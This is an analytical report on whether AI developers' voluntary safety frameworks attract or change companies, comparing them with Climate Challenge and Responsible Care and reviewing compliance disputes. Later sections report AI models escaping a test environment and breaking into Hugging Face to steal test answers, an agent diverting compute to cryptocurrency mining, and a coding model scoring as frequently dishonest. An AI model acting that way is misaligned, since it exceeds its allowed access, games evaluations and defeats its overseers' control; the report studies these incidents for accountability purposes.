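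The clearest example is Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement between the US Department of Energy and electric utilities to limit the utilities' greenhouse gas emissions. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2010) found that participants as a group did not reduce emissions more than other utilities between 1995 and 2000. But early joiners did more to cut emissions than late joiners, whose cooperation was largely symbolic. The early joiners were also under more political pressure in their home states, so their better record may owe as much to that pressure as to their own commitment.

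Evidence from ISO 14001 is similar. Michael Russo's 2009 study, as reported in the 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, found that early adopters had lower emissions. Russo also found that a facility's emissions fell further the longer it had operated under the standard. Late joiners can therefore look worse because they have had less time, so a fair comparison would measure both groups at the same interval after joining.

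Responsible Care fits the pattern less well. King and Lenox found no signs that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations. The firms that left were dirtier than those that had never belonged. Late entrants did not significantly change their performance after joining, but the founding members had not pulled ahead of non-members either.

### Three signs to look for elsewhere

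These programs suggest three signs that a voluntary program, including one for AI developers, is attracting firms for the wrong reasons or failing to change the firms that join. The signs need not appear together. Climate Challenge had the second and third. Responsible Care had the first, and it had the third for pollution but not for accidents.

1. **Worse performers join.** The best evidence is a comparison of joiners and outsiders from before either group could join. A comparison made afterwards mixes selection with whatever the program has done. It also matters whether firms chose the program itself or received it as part of a membership they already had.
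2. **Late joiners do less.** They should have had as much time as the early joiners before anyone compares them. Size and resources matter too, because a small firm that joins late may do less for lack of money.
3. **Members do not improve faster than outsiders.** Testing this requires measurements of both groups before and after joining. If the two improve equally, the program may have achieved nothing, or it may have pulled the outsiders along. A new law that binds everyone can also hide a difference that existed before.

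## Are later frameworks thinner than earlier ones?

On average, the three companies that published before the Seoul summit have fuller frameworks than the nine that published after it. But among those nine, the later frameworks score higher than the earlier ones. A company's size and closeness to the frontier seem to explain the scores better than publication date does, though twelve companies are too few to separate these explanations properly.

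Electric utilities that joined the Climate Challenge program late did less to cut emissions than those that joined early. If AI developers followed the same pattern, companies that wrote their frameworks around the deadline would have thinner ones. The table compares the three waves of publication, using SaferAI's 2025 totals and the number of METR's nine elements in each framework.

| First published | Companies | Mean SaferAI score | Range | Mean METR elements |
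|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 29% | 20–34% | 9 |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver | 10.5% | 10–11% | 6 |
| Early 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA | 17.3% | 8–24% | 7.1 |

Later frameworks score lower on average than earlier ones, but the size of the gap depends on which companies count as early. The pre-Seoul publishers lead the 2025 group by about 12 points. Magic and Naver also published well before the deadline, and including them lowers the early average to 21.6%, about 4 points ahead of the 2025 group. The medians are closer, at 20% and 18%. Randomly shuffling the twelve scores among the companies would give the five early publishers a lead at least this large about one time in five.

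Anthropic and OpenAI account for all of that lead. Without them, the early publishers average 13.7%, which is below the late publishers' average. Google DeepMind published nine months before the deadline and scored 20%, while Meta and G42 published around the deadline and scored 21% and 24%. G42's score is suspect because SaferAI helped write its framework, but leaving G42 out lowers the late average only to 16.2%, still above the early publishers' 13.7%.

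### Signatories with no framework

These averages leave out the eight signatories that had published no framework by December 2025. This makes the late group look better, because it excludes the companies least willing to write a framework. Fifteen signatories had no framework at the end of 2024. If the eight that still had none a year later count as zero, the average for the fifteen is 8%. Zero is too low for IBM and Samsung, which did publish something, but the true average would still be far below 17%.

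Late joiners can also be defined by when they signed, which is closer to Climate Challenge, where utilities joined by making an agreement. Of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024, ten had published frameworks by December 2025, with an average SaferAI score of 20.2%. Of the four that signed in February 2025, only Magic and NVIDIA had published frameworks, with an average score of 13.5%. Late signatories therefore published less often and scored lower. But four companies is a very small sample, and Magic wrote its framework before it signed.

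### Forum members and other companies

A large company with models near the frontier might write a fuller framework regardless of when it published. It has more staff, and its test results give it a reason to plan. According to METR, OpenAI found that its deep research models, before safeguards, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A company in that position has to decide which safeguards to use, while one whose models are far from any threshold can leave the details for later.

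The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Developers that published before Seoul scored 17 points higher than the 2025 group on risk treatment, which covers safeguards, but only 7 points higher on risk analysis and evaluation.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, roughly indicates which companies are large and near the frontier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies average 24% on SaferAI's measure, and the other six companies that published frameworks average 14%. If the scores were shuffled randomly among the twelve companies, the members would lead by at least this much less than 2% of the time.

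Comparing the companies in pairs gives a similar result. A forum member scores higher than a non-member in 32 of the 36 possible pairs, and all four exceptions involve G42. An early publisher scores higher than a late one in 21 of 35 pairs, not much more than the half expected by chance.

The next table divides the twelve companies by both date and membership.

| | Published 2023–24 | Published 2025 |
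|---|---|---|
| **Forum members** | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon |
| SaferAI score | 29% | 19% |
| METR elements | 9 | 8.7 |
| **Other publishers** | Magic, Naver | G42, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere |
| SaferAI score | 10.5% | 16% |
| METR elements | 6 | 6 |

Early publishers have higher SaferAI scores than late publishers among forum members, but lower scores among the other companies, even when G42 is excluded. METR's counts barely differ by publication date in either group. The best evidence that early publication is a good sign therefore comes from the forum members, and it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, since Google DeepMind scores about the same as the members that published late.

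Membership also explains less among late publishers, where members average only 3 points more than non-members. But excluding Anthropic and OpenAI weakens the membership explanation less than it weakens the date explanation. The remaining four members average 19%, compared with 14% for non-members.

Forum membership is an imperfect proxy for size and closeness to the frontier. NVIDIA, one of the world's largest companies, and xAI, which builds leading models, are not members, and both scored 16%. Membership is also voluntary, so members may have cared more about safety to begin with. The forum also publishes technical reports on implementing frameworks, which may have helped members write better ones. The gap between members and non-members could reflect any of these differences.

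### The White House commitments

An earlier set of voluntary promises provides a second test, which covers more companies and uses a different measure. In 2023 the White House secured eight commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

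Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the sixteen companies. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

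A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. A zero could therefore mean that a company hadn't done the work, or that it had done the work without publishing enough evidence of it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. Like SaferAI, Wang and colleagues judge companies by what they disclose, which favors those that publish a lot.

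The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers listed in the commitments, and only they got credit for sharing information with the government.

Scores were especially low for protecting model weights. Ten of the sixteen companies got no points for it in the detailed table, and the average was 23%. (The abstract says eleven companies and 17%, which would be right if Palantir had no points, but the table gives Palantir all three.)

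Earlier signatories did better:

| Signed | Companies | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

Apple had only five months to publish evidence, so its score is weak evidence about late joiners in general. But the July and September 2023 signatories both had more than fifteen months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap between those two groups' scores. They suggest that the July companies' business practices fitted the commitments better.

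That seems right, but it also weakens the case that signing early shows greater care. Six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are the forum's six members, who average 74.4%. The ten non-members average 40.7%. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, which is close to the non-member average and below the average for the September signatories. This suggests that the higher scores go with membership rather than early signing, though one company cannot settle the question.

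Forum membership also raised some scores directly. Companies could earn a point on one indicator by belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and most of those that earned it did so through the forum. But this was only one of thirty indicators, so it can explain only about 3 points of a 34-point gap.

A bigger problem is that companies in very different businesses made the same commitments. Wang and colleagues point out that a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models. More of the September signatories were companies of this kind. The mismatch could also raise a company's score. Fourteen of the sixteen got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

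### Were the late publishers already behind?

The evidence behind the White House scores stops on 31 December 2024, a few weeks before most of the late publishers released their frameworks. The scores therefore also give a rough picture of these companies before they published.

Eight of the twelve publishers are in the study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score an average of 80%, while the five that published in 2025 (Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere) average 60%. IBM and Inflection, which signed at Seoul but have no framework, average 45%. The companies that took longer to publish had already disclosed less, which is a sign of selection in the direction Climate Challenge would suggest.

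Part of the gap between early and late publishers arises because the researchers counted safety frameworks as evidence, and only the early publishers had one. Among the late publishers, the three forum members average 69%, while the two non-members, NVIDIA and Cohere, average 47%. That 22-point difference is twice the gap between early and late publishers within the forum.

The two studies also rank companies similarly. Of the 28 pairs among these eight companies, the White House scores and SaferAI's totals put 23 in the same order and three in the opposite order, with two ties. A company's framework score therefore seems to reflect fairly stable traits of the company, such as its resources or its habit of publishing, more than when it wrote the document.

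### Revised frameworks and borrowed ideas

SaferAI and METR assessed the frameworks in force in 2025. By then, all the developers that had published before the Seoul summit had revised their frameworks, while most of the late publishers were still on their first version. Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Some of the early publishers' lead may therefore come from having had extra time to revise, a problem that also affects studies of ISO 14001.

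A fair comparison would score every framework at the same age. METR came close in August 2024, when it compared the first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found the same main elements in all three. This suggests these frameworks were fairly complete from the start, at least by METR's measure.

But METR's list of elements grew out of what the first three frameworks had in common, so they were almost certain to do well on it. Later companies had to match a pattern the first three had set. SaferAI adapted its criteria from other industries, so they are less open to this objection. SaferAI also found the larger gap between early and late forum members.

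Companies that wrote their frameworks later could copy from earlier ones. By the end of 2024, they could read several finished frameworks and METR's comparison of three of them. A thin framework from 2025 is therefore harder to excuse than a thin one from 2023. A detailed framework from 2025 is also weaker evidence of care than one from 2023, since a company could produce it by rewording someone else's.

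Early publishers also borrowed from late ones. OpenAI took some of its criteria for deciding which dangers to include from Meta, and Stelling and colleagues praise both companies for stating their criteria. Part of OpenAI's score may therefore come from Meta's idea. Revision also doesn't always make a framework fuller. xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company removed them from the final version.

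The Midas Project's grades favor the early publishers. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks and faulted Meta and xAI, among others. But the three early publishers had already had between nine and seventeen months to improve their frameworks, while the late frameworks were only days old when the group graded them.

### Companies with little to govern

NVIDIA had no frontier models in development and Cohere focuses on business customers, so their low scores may reflect their business more than when they published. Without them, the 2025 group averages 19.4%, only about 2 points below the average for the five early publishers.

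That adjustment favors the late group, however, because it excludes companies for being behind the frontier only from that group. Magic and Naver, which published early, could also claim to trail the leading developers. Leaving them out as well raises the early average back to 29%, about 10 points above the late average, which is the same gap as among forum members.

Being behind is also only a partial excuse, since G42 managed a full framework with SaferAI's help.

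### Newer grades and newer publishers

The Future of Life Institute's grades provide a partial check on more recent frameworks. They cover the three developers that published before the Seoul summit and two that published late, Meta and xAI.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

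Among these five companies, those that published before the Seoul summit led by about one point on the institute's four-point scale in both editions. But the institute does not grade Magic, Naver or G42, the companies that fit this pattern worst, so its grades make publication date look like a better guide to a framework's thoroughness than it is.

Meta and xAI published their frameworks in the same month and had the same grade in December. Seven months later, their grades were almost a full letter apart. Meta had issued a second version in April, while the institute was still grading xAI's text from the previous August. Grades evidently depended on what a company did with its framework after publishing it, as well as on how late it published.

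DeepSeek published the newest framework in December 2026, too recently for any of these ratings to include it. Its rules for releasing weights are more specific than much of what Cohere or NVIDIA wrote in 2025, so it is unlikely to be the thinnest.

Z.ai may be moving in the same direction. Three of its staff contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work with Concordia AI. Helping to write a general framework does not commit Z.ai to following it, so this report still counts the company as a signatory that has not published its own. If it does adopt one, it will be about two years late but will have had more examples to learn from than any of the first twelve publishers.

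## Do companies with frameworks behave more safely than those without?

Companies with frameworks get slightly better ratings on average for how their products behave, but this lead depends on a few companies. There is no clear sign of the pattern King and Lenox found in Responsible Care, where firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members.

Comparing companies with and without frameworks is hard because AI developers have no record of safe behavior comparable to a factory's emissions record. Most ratings of AI companies are based partly on documents, so publishing a framework can raise a company's rating even if its behavior doesn't change.

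### Scores that already count the framework

In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, the five companies that had a framework by June have an average overall score of 1.78, compared with 0.64 for the four that had none. Using this gap as evidence that publishers are safer is circular, because publishing a framework itself raises a company's score. One of the index's six domains is the quality of the framework, and another gives credit for keeping the Seoul commitments.

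Comparing the domains separately avoids much of this problem. The averages below use the institute's point scale for letter grades, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C 2.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0.

| Domain | Five publishers | Four non-publishers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.18 | 1.42 |
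| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.03 | 0.45 |

The gap between publishers and non-publishers is smallest for current harms, the domain meant to cover "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Every publisher outscores every non-publisher on frameworks, but on current harms a publisher outscores a non-publisher in only 13 of 20 pairs. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both non-publishers, each got a C-, higher than the publishers Meta (D-) and xAI (F).

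### What nine companies can show

Five companies picked at random from the nine would lead the other four on current harms by at least this much about one time in four. The lead also depends on individual companies. Without Anthropic, the publishers' average falls to 1.18. Without Mistral, the non-publishers' average rises to 1.37, and the gap almost disappears.

The gap was similarly small in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, which did not include Mistral. Publishers averaged 1.46 on current harms and non-publishers 1.20. The institute has since added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the domain, so the two editions do not measure quite the same thing.

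xAI has a framework but got an F on current harms, while Alibaba has none and got a C-, better than some companies with frameworks. These grades disprove the claim that companies with frameworks always do better, but the index's sample of nine companies is too small to detect a moderate average difference. It also includes only five of the first twelve companies to publish frameworks.

Some of the indicators reflect a company's business or its country's laws. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their best models, which lets users remove the safeguards, while all five companies with frameworks keep theirs private. This difference in conduct probably has more to do with how the companies compete than with whether they wrote a framework. Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated text, so the three Chinese developers have a safeguard that the institute could not find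 at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

### Signing without publishing

The index allows a rough comparison of three groups: companies that published a framework, two that promised one at Seoul but did not publish it, and two that did neither.

| Group, as of June 2026 | Grades on current harms | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Signed and published | Anthropic B-, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C, Meta D-, xAI F | 1.48 |
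| Signed, no framework | Z.ai C-, Mistral F | 0.85 |
| Never signed | Alibaba Cloud C-, DeepSeek D- | 1.20 |

Companies that signed but did not publish have the lowest average, as one would expect if some of them wanted the reputation without the work. But Z.ai and Mistral are at opposite ends of the non-publishers' range, so the group's average describes neither of them. Signing by itself makes almost no difference. The seven signatories average 1.30, a tenth of a point above the two companies that never signed.

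### Safety benchmarks

The index also reports scores on four sets of standard tests. Two from Stanford, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. TrustLLM also tests truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure and resists hijacking. Meta's model has no scores, so the averages cover four companies that have published frameworks and four that have not.

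| Benchmark | Publishers | Non-publishers | Non-publishers without Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 45 | 60 | 57 |

(Two of Google DeepMind's averages do not match its scores on the individual parts. Recalculating them would change the publishers' figures to 0.87 on HELM Safety and 0.85 on AIR-Bench.)

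Publishers lead on all four measures, but without Mistral, only their lead on the Center for AI Safety's tests is still large. One of those tests, which checks whether models refuse dangerous virology questions, is close to what the frameworks cover. Publishers did better on it on average, though one did about as badly as the non-publishers.

Safeguards also vary widely among companies with frameworks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI found more than hundredfold differences in safeguard strength among four leading models, all from such companies. It tested no models from companies without frameworks, so its ranking does not show how the two groups compare.

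A product that scores well on benchmarks may still be unsafe in use. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. Harm was associated more often with misuse, weak governance or how a system was deployed than with a defect in the model. Jiao and colleagues call this finding provisional because the coders agreed only moderately on which failure was to blame in each case. In one incident, a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The model made an ordinary error, and the harm came from the school's response to it.

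### Tests before release

The two groups differ most clearly in what they disclose about testing. According to the Future of Life Institute, all five companies that had published frameworks had described tests of whether a recent model could help with biological or chemical weapons. None of the other four had described such tests in any detail. Z.ai reported how well its model found software vulnerabilities, but to show the model's skill rather than to assess risk.

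This is better evidence than a promise to test, because the companies ran the tests. But frameworks typically call for such tests, and publishing the results shows that a company is following its framework, so the measure is partly circular in the same way. It also doesn't count private testing. The publishers' testing also had large gaps. The institute's reviewers found that no company had run a controlled trial of how much the flagship models they graded help people do dangerous work, and that almost none had an independent review of its safety tests.

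Companies can also take precautions without a framework. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In October, it reported that the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had new limits on cyber offence. Moonshot did not sign the Seoul commitments either.

### Incident records

Companies that have published frameworks look worse than those that haven't, judging by the incidents in the index. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides they blame on chatbots. Researchers found that xAI's Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. Incidents at companies without frameworks mostly involve data and security. DeepSeek left more than a million records open to the internet, including users' chats, and hackers stole source code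 from Mistral.

Comparing incident counts is unfair to companies with many users. Suppose one company has a billion users and 50 serious incidents, and another has 50 million users and 5 incidents. The first has ten times as many incidents but half the rate per user. The companies that published frameworks include the makers of some of the most widely used chatbots, and they face American courts and close press scrutiny.

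Some incidents are also weak evidence about a company's AI. The reviewers cited a $375 million penalty against Meta over child safety, but the jury's verdict concerned Meta's platforms in general, and Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots.

Incident databases don't solve these problems. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three of them and found 9,001 incidents since 2016. About two thirds came from a monitor that groups news stories, so a company that journalists ignore will appear to have a better record. The databases also define incidents differently. The paper studied 1,901 of the incidents in detail and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

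A count of incidents can even make honest companies look less safe. Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty targets. Alibaba researchers reported that an AI agent, without instructions, had opened a connection out of the company's network during training and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. Both companies would have cleaner records if they had not looked for such behaviour or disclosed it.

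Most of these harms are also outside the frameworks' scope. A company could have excellent protections against biological weapons and still fail to stop its image generator from undressing people. No incident in the index comes close to the thousands of deaths that OpenAI and Anthropic use to define severe harm, so companies can only be compared on smaller harms. That comparison is useful only if companies that are careless about smaller harms also tend to be careless about severe ones.

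### Capable developers carry more risk and publish more often

A developer with a very capable model faces a greater risk of misuse, because the model can give an attacker more help. It also has more reason to write a framework, because its models may be close to a danger threshold. This selection effect means that developers that publish frameworks could have more dangerous products than those that don't, even if every framework made its company safer.

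Research on cybersecurity has found a similar pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues cite studies in which companies that warned investors about cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later, presumably because companies with more exposure had more to warn about. The link weakened after American regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. The Seoul deadline may have had a similar effect on frameworks.

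Differences in model capability can also make companies with frameworks look safer. The companies with the best models tend to have more money for safety staff, filters and outside testing, and might have spent it on these even without a framework. A fair comparison would have to adjust for model capability, number of users and whether a company releases its weights, which is hardly possible with nine companies.

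### How Chinese regulation affects the comparison

Three of the four companies in the index without a published framework are Chinese, so any difference between the groups may partly reflect a difference between countries. Chinese AI companies face binding rules on content, privacy and labelling, and regulators can fine them up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, or suspend a service. Companies often follow voluntary standards, and even rules still in draft, to stay on good terms with the government. The Future of Life Institute suggests this may partly explain why they make fewer voluntary promises of their own.

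A Chinese company without a framework may therefore be following many safety rules, but few of them concern the dangers that frameworks address. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the dangerous abilities of large models, but its testing requirement focuses on cyberattacks. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reports that Chinese safety tests focus more on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests give more weight to frontier risks and malicious use.

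Chinese developers should therefore do relatively well on everyday harms and badly on disclosure about severe ones, and the index's grades roughly fit this. Regulation may reasonably explain why a company did not write a framework, but it doesn't show that the company has prepared for a dangerous model in another way.

### What a proper test would need

A proper test would measure the same behavior in two groups of companies, before and after one group adopted frameworks. For example, it could measure the share of major models that each company tests for dangerous abilities before release. The figures below are invented.

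| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopt a framework | 40% | 80% | +40 points |
| Similar companies that do not | 20% | 50% | +30 points |

Adopters improved by 40 points, and similar companies without frameworks improved by 30, so the estimated effect of adopting a framework is 10 points. The adopters' 30-point lead in the later figures overstates this effect because 20 points of it existed before anyone adopted.

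Companies may improve their safety without a framework. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, a LessWrong post, tracked model families over a year and found that measured risks stayed low for GPT and Claude. They rose and then fell for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, three companies that had no framework at the time.

As in the factory studies, the estimate could be wrong if the two groups would have changed by different amounts anyway, or if non-adopters copy adopters' safeguards. A company may also change its practices while drafting its framework, so the "before" measurement should be taken well before publication. The most useful data would come from outside testers who run the same tests on every company's models, because relying on company reports would again favor companies that disclose more.

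Researchers do not appear to have published such a study. Wang and colleagues came closest when they scored companies on the White House commitments. The companies that published frameworks in 2025 already scored higher on average than IBM and Inflection, which have no framework. This is mild evidence against the idea that worse performers were more likely to publish. But a company could earn a point for a good step even if its other conduct contradicted it. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

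The study also measured each company only once, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to make clear what they did because of it.

DeepSeek may offer the best test so far. It adopted its framework in December 2026, and outsiders had already tested several of its models. Anyone who kept a copy of its older open-weight models can still use them, so researchers can run new tests on models from before and after adoption. They could then compare any change with changes in models from Z.ai and Alibaba, which face the same national rules and have no known frameworks. One company cannot settle the question for the whole industry, and the comparison would lose much of its value if Z.ai or Alibaba soon published a framework too.

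## Have companies followed their frameworks and kept them as strong?

Companies have followed their frameworks unevenly, and at least one has weakened its own. Anthropic and OpenAI both added expensive safeguards when a model reached or approached a capability threshold, and OpenAI delayed one model. But OpenAI, Google and xAI have each faced credible complaints that they released a model without doing what their frameworks required. Anthropic was the first company to promise to pause, the commitment that could cost companies the most, but it withdrew its general pause commitment in February 2026.

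Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, cut their pollution no faster than other chemical firms. Nobody has measured AI developers well enough to repeat that comparison. The next best test is whether a framework has ever led a company to make a sacrifice it would otherwise have avoided.

Many of the complaints come from the Midas Project, which records policy changes and apparent breaches on its Watchtower site. Gallagher summarizes its findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group wants binding standards and independent checks, so it has a reason to emphasize failures, but it gives dates and figures that the companies can dispute.

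### OpenAI's misalignment safeguards

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI applied that rating even though it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, according to its system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, as well as against theft and misuse, if the company uses such a model widely in-house. The misalignment safeguards should catch a model that deceives its developers or evades their control. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

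OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. Its tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company also called its own wording "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

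The text supports the critics' reading, though not decisively. OpenAI set out the rule in a table with one column for the risks of a High model and another for the safeguards. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", is in the risk column. A separate table adds that a misalignment report may be necessary when a model combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any area. That suggests OpenAI meant autonomy to matter, but the passage also covers biology and self-improvement, so OpenAI may have meant it to extend the cybersecurity rule, not limit it.

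*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had already called it unclear whether the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity after the event. The commentary is unlikely to have favored OpenAI, since its author describes the company as "very untrustworthy on AI safety".

The Midas Project's better argument is that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes and its own staff's judgment. It had assumed without proof, as a precaution, that the model's hacking ability reached the higher level, but it did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

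### The Hugging Face breach

The February dispute concerned a model's use inside OpenAI. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every internal run in which a model used tools. It also concluded, from tests run afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. This shows that customers were using the models under stronger protections than OpenAI's own test environment had. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke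 its rule, because a test may not count as "large-scale internal deployment".

Several critics went further and argued that the models had already reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

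The critics' case seems stronger on the second route, though it depends on how well defended Hugging Face was and how new the attack was. Even Johnston conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left OpenAI room to disagree on the first route. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not directly answer whether the models were Critical and promised a technical report. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High but gave no separate rating for the unreleased model.

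### Google's duty to test again

Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

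The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher thinks Deep Think had probably been running on the new model since its launch, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week.

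That is an inference from timing, and the benchmark comparison is not quite fair because it sets a slower reasoning mode against the ordinary model. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence about weapons or hacking capabilities. Still, Google's first answer did not address its own clause, which depends on how much performance has improved, whatever the underlying model is called. If Google did run the additional tests, it may have met its duty to evaluate and failed only to share the results with outsiders.

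### xAI's honesty limit

In August 2025, xAI promised not to release a model that was dishonest half the time or more on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had been dishonest 71.9% of the time on the test.

xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's computer than when it chats. This objection is persuasive, since a coding agent that misreports what it has done can leave behind faults that nobody looks for. Of the three disputes over compliance, this is the clearest breach, and it came too soon for xAI to blame changed circumstances.

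Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49%. xAI may have trained it to be just honest enough to pass, or the narrow margin may be a coincidence.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

The best evidence that a framework can restrain a company comes from OpenAI's Astra model. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day, before anyone outside the company had the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a frontier developer delaying a model specifically over cyber concerns.

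| Date (2026) | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Pauses internal work on Astra that falls short of new security controls, and monitors all its use of tools |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run under the new controls |
| 1 September | Rates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |

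On a strict reading, OpenAI's halt rule required the company to stop all work on Astra until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model came that close to Critical. In mid-August, it still described that update as future work while continuing to train Astra in environments that met its new controls.

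OpenAI could answer that its rule required it only to *specify* safeguards, that its August announcement listed new ones, and that on 7 August it had not yet determined that Astra was Critical. These points are fair, but they show how little the halt clause requires. OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its rule more closely than its wording.

In its September account, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach. The extra monitoring of Astra, the pause in work that didn't meet the new controls, and the limits on access are easier to credit to the framework. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored activity by roughly 20%. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a monitor's top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run.

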